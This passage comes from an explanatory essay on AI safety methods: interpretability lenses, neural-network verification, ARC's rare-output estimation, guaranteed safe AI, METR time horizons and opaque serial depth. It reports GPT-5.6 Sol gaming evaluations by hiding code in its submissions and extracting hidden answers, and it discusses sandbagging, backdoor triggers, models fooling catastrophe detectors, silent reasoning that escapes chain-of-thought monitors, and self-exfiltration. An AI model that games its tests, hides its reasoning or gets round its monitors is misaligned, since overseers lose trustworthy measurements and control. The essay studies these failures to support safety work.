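Gurnee and colleagues describe the set of lens directions in terms of global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. They can then report and reason with that information, while routine processing continues outside the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

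The theory led to testable predictions. If the lens directions work like a workspace, removing the most active ones should damage flexible reasoning more than routine tasks. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step to nearly zero, but left sentiment judgements and multiple-choice answers almost unaffected. Different tasks should also be able to use the same concept. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials of this type, which also covered months, animals and numbers, the swap put the expected answer first in 76, and in 101 at double strength. It worked particularly badly for numbers. The comparison with a workspace is therefore useful but far from exact.

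*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is an invited response to the work. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, see close parallels and important differences between the brain and the model. Human working memory holds about three or four items, while the model has roughly 25 active directions, though many of those are redundant and may amount to about six distinct ideas. The brain also sustains its workspace through feedback loops. A language model has no such loops while it computes a word, and can extend its reasoning beyond a fixed number of layers only by writing text and reading it back. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, replicates some of the findings on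 an open-weight model.

None of this yet supplies the honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted. One encouraging sign is that when Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens even if the model didn't say them. But the lens lists words without showing how they fit together, and the reporter has to distinguish what has happened from what a person will think has happened. "Diamond", "stolen" and "guard" could mean that somebody has stolen the diamond, or only that the guard will think it has been stolen.

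Gurnee and colleagues don't think monitoring these directions would be enough to rule out dangerous plans. A harmful behaviour might become so routine that it no longer passes through the workspace, much as line-breaking doesn't. The basic lens has directions only for words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. A developer could use it to look for "bridge" or "unsafe", but it has no entry for what a structural engineer would conclude about the bridge after a day's thought.

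## What can be proved in the network's own terms?

A developer can make claims about a network without finding any human concept inside it. The weights, inputs and outputs are all numbers, so some of these claims have mathematical proofs. It is still unclear how large a network the proofs can cover, and whether the properties they establish have much to do with safety.

### Covering every input in a region

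Local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged, is probably the most familiar property of this kind. Write N_j(x) for the network's score for label j on input x, and c for the label it gives to a particular input x₀. The network is robust at x₀ up to a distance ε if

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i, N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every other label j

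Tests can try only some of these inputs, so a proof has to deal with the whole region at once. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.35

The network answers "yes" when y is positive. At the input (1, 0), both neurons equal 1 and y is 0.35, so the answer is "yes". Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, one layer at a time:

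1. With ε = 0.05, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. So y is at least 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.35 = 0.15, which proves that the answer stays "yes".
2. With ε = 0.1, both neurons lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and the lower bound on y is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.35 = −0.05. This proves nothing.
3. The claim is true all the same. In this region y equals 2x₂ + 0.35, which never falls below 0.15. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1.
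4. Splitting the region at x₁ = 1 repairs the proof. In each half, the bound on y is 0.05.

Repeated splitting can prove a great deal, but halving the range of each of 30 inputs already gives about a billion boxes. The best tools therefore track how neurons depend on the same inputs when computing bounds, and split only where it helps.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest annual contest between such tools. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or for finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. These are some of the networks in the contest, with their parameters (weights and biases) counted together:

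| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS-Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The organisers set these networks as problems, which doesn't mean that any tool solved them. A trillion-parameter language model would be about 7,000 times the size of the largest of them.

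The sentence classifiers come closest to language-model safety. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and another to recognise requests for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark takes generated rephrasings of a sentence and uses the smallest box that contains all their lists. The task is to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. This is a precise property of the classifier, but a proof of it wouldn't cover every way of asking the question, because another rephrasing could fall outside the box. It also wouldn't cover the model that produced the lists.

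Even these proofs are partly about an ideal. As Ladner and colleagues explain, many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, and rounding can make a counterexample very close to a boundary appear or disappear. But engineers can estimate rounding error, much as Norton's experimenter can measure friction.

### How understanding shortens a proof

If a network has few enough possible inputs, we can prove a claim about its behaviour by running it on all of them. Suppose a small transformer has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and a computer could try each one.

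*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used this type of task to test whether understanding a network's mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. The transformers it studied had a single layer of attention, the operation that decides how much each item in the input contributes to the output. If a researcher finds that the model attends mostly to the largest number and then outputs whatever it attended to, a proof can check these two facts separately. Roughly, it checks which number gets more attention in each of 64² = 4,096 pairs, and then checks that the model correctly copies each of the 64 numbers.

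*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result as a program V(θ, E) that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A bad explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false, so the bound's strength also measures how good the explanation is. Swapping activations, as in causal abstraction, tests an explanation only on the cases tried.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can be used to measure how faithful an explanation is. They couldn't shorten the part of the proofs about copying by much, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from the proofs. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since continued this line of work.

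The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Suppose an explanation accounts for nearly everything a layer does, but leaves 1,000 errors of size 0.01. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the total is usually around 0.3. Each further layer can increase the worst-case error. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and asking what typically happens.

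### Explanations that can turn out wrong

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, has pursued this idea for several years. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with the study of how networks work inside. It develops heuristic explanations, which are formal arguments that treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. These are weaker than proofs because a new connection can overturn them.

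In *ARC progress update* (2025), ARC researcher Eric gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds once in a million cases and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only millions. If someone then shows that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to one in 10¹².

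People don't need to understand these explanations, because an algorithm would read them. Eric expects them to be written in a formal language, to be as incomprehensible as the network itself, and perhaps to be as long. Nothing in an explanation has to correspond to a human concept, so ARC can avoid ontology identification at this stage.

ARC also needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and has proposed surprise accounting for this. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Suppose a network answers "no" to all of 1,000 inputs. If we treat the answers as independent, each with a 50% chance of being "no", the results carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A researcher then notices that one bias is so negative that the answer is always "no". Specifying which bias, and how extreme it is, might take 30 bits, after which the answers aren't surprising at all. The total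 falls from 1,000 bits to 30. Listing the 1,000 answers wouldn't help, because the list would take 1,000 bits.

This approach can work only if surprising behaviour always has an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this idea as a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits without losing information. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, about 1,024 of them would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

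The conjecture is that there is a fast program V, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice, such that

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

So any circuit with the surprising property P also has some feature that the fast program V can recognise and that random circuits rarely have. V's acceptance of a circuit doesn't have to prove that the circuit has P, since V may also accept some circuits without it. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) states a version for very wide random neural networks, which are closer to the systems people care about. The paper leaves open whether that version is true.

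### Estimating how often something rare happens

ARC sees these explanations as mainly useful for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to appear in tests. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032 (Hilton 2025, in *Low probability estimation*). This trigger may almost never appear in today's inputs but will be common in 2032. Testing can't rule out such rare failures, because showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

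*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared methods on very small transformers. Two methods used importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. In one comparison, their average errors on the paper's scale were 2.2 and 3.3. Two methods that extrapolated from the model's activations had errors of 3.8 and 5.8, and a constant guess had an error of 6.5.

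*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats quantities inside the model as independent when they are only uncorrelated. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into stages. If each of six stages follows the previous one 10% of the time, the whole event has a probability of one in a million, and a few hundred samples per stage may be enough to estimate it.

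In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete standard for its own estimates, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights and a short explanation and does at least as well as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, this means it can't assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has.

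Suppose there is a simple reason to expect a network to output 1 half the time, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 100%. A mechanistic estimator stays very close to 50% because it has not found an explanation for the 100 results. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce the same misleading sampling estimate, so staying near 50% is less perverse than it looks.

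ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the programme's clearest success so far. MLPs are plain layered networks, and these had random weights and inputs. The simplest case is a single neuron that outputs max(0, z), where z follows the standard normal distribution. We can calculate its average output without running it, and the answer is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

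In a deeper network the values are only roughly normal, so the algorithm also passes corrections from layer to layer. These corrections, called cumulants, describe variances, correlations and more complicated patterns. For a layer width of n and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For about the cost of a million runs, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%. (By the clock it was often slower than sampling, since ARC hadn't optimised the code.)

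However, the method relies on the networks being random, and random networks do nothing useful. Training can make some complicated pattern among the neurons important, and the algorithm would have to identify which pattern to track. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder. In 2025 ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It has also opened the estimation problem to the public through a contest with the platform AIcrowd.

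### Can ARC explain a trained network?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. One of his objections is that an algorithm that builds an explanation has a limited budget, so it has to decide which parts of the network's behaviour are worth explaining. He considers this problem of capacity allocation unsolved, extremely hard, and crucial for explaining anything interesting.

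*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a current ARC researcher, acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice for an estimator. The overview says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

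Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

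These odds seem fair given the evidence. Results on random networks can support the first bet, but the second is about what training produces, and ARC has hardly any results on that.

### Finding the context where a model misbehaves

A developer could look for a case in which a model misbehaves, instead of estimating how often it does. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, consider a model that behaves well in some context A, but in some sense "knows" of a related context B in which it would insert a backdoor into code or tell a lie. The problem is to produce B, given A. They find this problem frustratingly concrete, because B is just a string that gives a bad result when the model is run on it.

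The corresponding safety property has the same shape as local robustness:

for every context B in the set S, bad(N(B)) = 0

Here bad(…) is 1 if the output is bad and 0 otherwise. This property covers inputs that nobody has tested, unlike an exploration guarantee, which covers policies that training never tried. Neither the formula nor the search refers to what an expert would conclude after a day's thought. If someone finds a bad context, a single run usually confirms it, or a few runs if the model samples its words at random.

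Finding a context that triggers the behaviour is much harder. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible contexts of 100 pieces. *Eliciting bad contexts* suggests using the model's internals to guide the search, for instance by looking for text that activates a feature connected with deception. *ContextBench*, a set of tests for such methods, found that current ones struggle to produce fluent text that triggers the behaviour. Fluency matters because a model's response to gibberish may be a poor guide to how it treats real users.

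Some bad contexts may be impossible to find. Eric mentions a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the number in the earlier example of an obfuscated argument. Anyone with the factors could trigger the behaviour, but no known method can find them. So even a very good search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no bad context exists.

### Where human terms come back

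The formula for bad contexts does not refer to the expert, but somebody has to define "bad". A program can easily check whether an output contains a particular string, but whether the output contains a lie depends on what is true, and perhaps on what the model represents as true.

Rare-output estimation has the same gap. With D for the distribution of inputs, the safety claim is

Pr_{x∼D} [ C(N(x)) = 1 ] ≤ δ

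C is a catastrophe detector, meant to output 1 if the output of the network N is catastrophic. Eric suggests building C from a group of language models that investigate each output carefully. C is then a network too, so an estimator could in principle analyse C and N together. But even a perfect estimate would only measure how often C raises an alarm. If C flags one output in 10¹², but one in a million is catastrophic in a way that C misses, the claim that C rarely raises an alarm is true but nearly useless. Eric points out that a model smarter than C might deliberately find outputs that C misses.

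ARC hopes to deal with this through mechanistic anomaly detection, which would explain why C normally stays silent and flag any case where it stays silent for a different reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes this as one of the two tasks ARC wanted its explanations for, alongside estimating low probabilities. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

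The overview also notes that ARC has spent very little time lately on the question "Aligned to what?" ARC's preferred answer is to defer to the user's future self on hard questions, which brings back the chain of successors and its problems of drift and manipulation. A programme that starts from weights and cumulants would therefore still need an idealised human process to determine what it should measure.

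D also comes from outside the network. The overview argues that developers can safely learn D from samples because, although training may have shaped the model to look good to them, nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This seems right for data from most users, but not for data from people who try to make the model fail.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a framework that makes the human terms explicit. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. A specification might require, for example, that following the AI's advice raises the probability of a power cut by at most 0.01% compared with doing nothing.

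Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for the harms people fear most. A proof that a new drug is safe would need a model of every relevant reaction in the human body, and it wouldn't cover any reaction the model left out. It would also need accurate data about each patient. A general harm such as "people lose control over their future" has no agreed definition to put in a specification. A proof might give false confidence, because readers notice the word "proved" and overlook the assumptions.

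Defenders reply that engineers already rely on calculations with imperfect models. Modellers can represent their ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of one, and a monitor can raise an alarm when observations stop matching the model. People can also inspect a specification and argue about it, which nobody can do with a trillion weights. And a proof about an energy grid requires only a good model of the grid, not of the whole world.

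The framework looks promising where engineers already have trusted models and agree on what counts as failure, but the critics seem right about open-ended agents, where their objections are strongest.

The British research agency ARIA has been the framework's most prominent funder, through its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". It has since stopped the machine-learning part of the programme. In an interview published in November 2025, its leaders said they expected ordinary frontier models to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon, and thought it more likely than not that they would select no team for the next phase (ARIA, 2025).

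Programme director Nora Ammann sets out ARIA's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools that let AI agents produce mathematical models and proofs. It also dropped the gatekeeper consensus as its main aim because timely international agreement had become less likely, and it now aims to make society more resilient. Cybersecurity is the first application, and the programme ends in late 2027.

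Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. ARIA therefore also funds tools that show people a specification's edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how those affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

### Provable properties and harmful ones

The properties that researchers can prove tend to be compatible with a lot of harm:

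| Claim | Can anyone establish it today? | How it could be true of a harmful system |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an image never change its label | For some networks | The label is wrong |
| A model never outputs a particular string | A filter can enforce it | The model says the same thing in other words |
| A detector flags fewer than one output in a billion | Not for a trained language model | The detector misses one kind of harm |
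| A plan is safe according to a world model | For some well-understood systems | The world model leaves something out |
| Using the system harms nobody | No | It couldn't |

The last claim in the table is the one people want, but it is the only one that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Claims further down the table are generally more informative about harm but depend on more definitions from outside the network. This is only a tendency, and it might fail where a harm has a simple formal description. Software is the most promising place to look for exceptions.

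### Proofs about what the network writes

A developer who asks a network for a computer program can ignore how the network works and prove something about the program. Suppose she wants a function f that sorts lists. Her specification says that for every list L,

- f(L) is in increasing order;
- f(L) contains the same items as L, each the same number of times.

The network supplies both the program and a proof, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. The network doesn't have to be honest, because even a scheming one can't get a false proof past a correct checker. But the specification has to be right. If the developer forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

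Some properties of software are both easy to formalise and closely related to harm. "No program can read another program's memory" is precise, and it rules out a class of attacks. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel held up when experts tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Historically, the work of writing proofs has grown too fast as systems get larger, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

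A similar method works for some physical systems, including ones that a network controls. Suppose a network runs a pump that fills a 100-litre tank at up to 2 litres per second. A monitor reads the level once a second, and at 90 litres or more it hands control to a simple backup that shuts the pump off within 3 seconds. At most 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 litres can flow in after the level reaches 90, so the level never passes 98 litres, whatever the network does. The proof assumes a reliable sensor and a pump that can't exceed its rated speed, but it doesn't depend on the network's weights.

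So the trade-off has exceptions, but they are limited. Many programs can meet the same specification, and a malicious network could pick one that leaks secrets through something the specification doesn't mention, such as how long the program takes to run. If an AI also helps to write the specification, people have to be able to spot what it left out. The proof checker needs scrutiny too. The team behind vibecheck, which finished second out of 13 tools in the verification competition, built it over two months using Claude Code, an AI programming agent. When such a tool reports that a property holds, the scoring rules described by Ladner and colleagues don't require a proof that a separate program can check. The answer stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

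The research agent in the debate safety case is a harder test. It could attach proofs of the mathematical claims in its papers, and a proof that its code never opens a network connection. But if it concludes that a new training method makes models honest, a proof checker can't assess this until somebody has defined honesty for a trained network.

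## Can human thinking time measure what a network can do?

A developer who can't prove that a network is honest may still be able to show that it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument, and researchers often state it in human working time. For example:

1. To copy itself to outside servers and keep running there, a model would have to do work that takes a skilled engineer at least a week.
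2. The model can't do work that takes a skilled engineer a week.
3. So the model can't copy itself to outside servers and keep running there.

The expert's day of thought was a standard for correct answers, whereas the week here only measures how hard the task is. Researchers use a test or the outcome to judge whether the model has succeeded. They can also hire people and time them on the task, so they don't have to ask what somebody would hypothetically have done.

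METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made an argument like this about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Partly because of this estimate, METR judged the model unlikely to automate AI research or to replicate itself outside human control.

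### From timed attempts to a horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it in five steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks that a program can score. One takes people 3 seconds (pick the shell script from four file names), one takes 56 minutes (write a script that converts data between two formats), and one takes 8 hours (make a financial testing tool 30 times faster).
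2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded whether it succeeded. How long the model took doesn't matter.
4. They fitted a curve to each model's results.
5. They read off the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

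With t for the length of a task, the curve is

Pr(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives 1/2 when t = h. A larger β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, β is about 0.86.

On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the failures don't count towards a task's length. "A two-hour task" therefore means one that takes two hours for the people who succeed at it.

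Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) has since moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and the new estimates mostly fall within the earlier intervals. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The same day, it added a warning to its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

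### A horizon is not a ceiling

A 50% horizon of two hours doesn't establish the second premise of the inability argument, that the model can't do a week's work. With β = 0.86, the curve gives the model about a 7% chance on a 40-hour task. The chance falls to 1% only at roughly 415 hours, or two and a half months of full-time work.

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a simpler model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. Both curves pass through 50% at two hours, so in Ord's model the success rate halves with every additional two hours, and the chance of completing a 40-hour task is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, so nobody has tested which curve is right for a 40-hour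 task.

A model can also retry a task, but its attempts aren't independent. If they were, ten attempts with a 7% chance each would give about a 52% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run. The usual curve with independent runs would predict about 60%. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

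So retrying helps less than the simple calculation suggests. But this also means a "7% chance" may describe a set of week-long tasks, a few of which the model can do nearly every time. Anyone making a safety argument has to show that the harmful task isn't one of those few.

### Eleven hours, or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

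The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs. The last column uses the formula above, with β still at 0.86, to show what each estimate would imply about a week's work:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 25% |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 62% |
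| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 84% |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

It isn't obvious how to treat the runs in which Sol cheated in an inability argument, because they don't show whether it could have done the tasks properly. Counting them as successes exaggerates the skill that the tasks were meant to test. But somebody who claims that a model can't do something should make the assumption least favourable to that claim. Here that means counting the runs as successes, which gives a figure far beyond the range that METR trusts. Getting around a test environment is also a skill that would help a model to escape from a company's servers.

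METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which both suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models. This inference is reasonable but weaker than the inability argument, because it depends on the other models being safe and on Sol not being unexpectedly capable.

METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test could fail tasks on purpose, which would lower its measured time horizon and make an inability argument look stronger. METR's result doesn't suggest that Sol did this, but a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish deliberate failure from inability.

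In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using just five tasks and asking the narrower question of whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What human time leaves out

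How long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained a piece of software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. Work that fills a contractor's 40-hour week could therefore take a maintainer two to eight hours. Models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If an expert estimates that a harmful project would take "a week", meaning a week for someone who knows the system well, the developer can't compare that week with METR's hours.

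The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship in METR's method with a flexible one, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Above and below that range, longer tasks were reliably harder. So a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also point out that for 29% of the tasks the "human time" is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid timings. Adding tasks longer than 30 hours may reveal another flat stretch or a steep one.

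In other kinds of work, the time a task takes people can completely fail to predict whether a model will succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found that human time was a poor predictor of success on questions about videos. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Ord points out that AI systems fail at some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics, yet can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. A model can therefore succeed at a week-long programming project and fail at a puzzle that takes a person two minutes. The concern for safety is that a network might easily do a harmful task that would take people months.

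Some harms don't require a long task. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could share them out. By the same rule, writing a personalised scam message to each of 10,000 people is a ten-minute task done 10,000 times, though it would take one person about ten months. A short horizon doesn't protect against this kind of harm. It might not protect against a large number of cooperating agents either, if they can divide a long project into short pieces. It is uncertain whether projects divide that well, and the same uncertainty applies to the people in HCH.

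Critics have also argued that the published horizons are too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that models manage much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks. This matters a great deal for predictions about employment. It is less reassuring about safety, because an attacker can choose a tidy target, and an employee who gives up on an AI after one bad answer hasn't shown that the AI couldn't do the work.

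Even a perfect measurement would not show how the network does the tasks. Two models could have the same horizon even if one remembers similar programs from its training and the other plans each program from scratch. The horizon is based on how much effort the tasks take humans, not on the model's weights or activations.

### Answering without writing anything down

Most current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text or have another model monitor it for signs of a harmful plan. Monitoring works only if a model has to write down the important parts of its planning. Researchers therefore want to know how much a model can work out within its activations, without writing it down.

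In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, applied METR's method to this question. He gave models fairly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning that it solved about half of the problems that take people that long. The best models' horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months, and another year at that rate would bring it to about nine minutes.

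The human times in this experiment are less reliable than METR's because Greenblatt didn't time people on the problems, but asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical contestant would take. Maths problems with a single numerical answer may also be a poor guide to other kinds of silent thought, such as working out how to mislead a colleague. Greenblatt also found that some models did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times, even though repetition adds no information.

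### Counting the longest silent chain

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) start from the network's design instead of its test results. They break its computation into simple operations that each take at most two numbers. They then look for chains in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that doesn't pass through anything people can read.

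Take a small network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output, in which every neuron applies max(0, z):

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function, which adds 2 to the depth.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and applies the function (1). This adds 4.
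3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2), which adds 3.

The network does 47 operations, but most of them can happen at the same time, so its depth is only 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B when each model processes the longest text it accepts. These are upper bounds because a better arrangement of the operations might compute the same function in fewer steps.

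A standard language model can pass information from its last layers back to its first only by writing a word and reading it, so the depth count restarts at every word. Some newer designs remove this limit. In one, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. If Gemma 3 1B did this 1,000 times before answering, its depth would be about 4.5 million.

The result therefore depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma produces a whole passage at once and then revises it up to 48 times, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret the intermediate drafts, but approaches 48 times if they can't.

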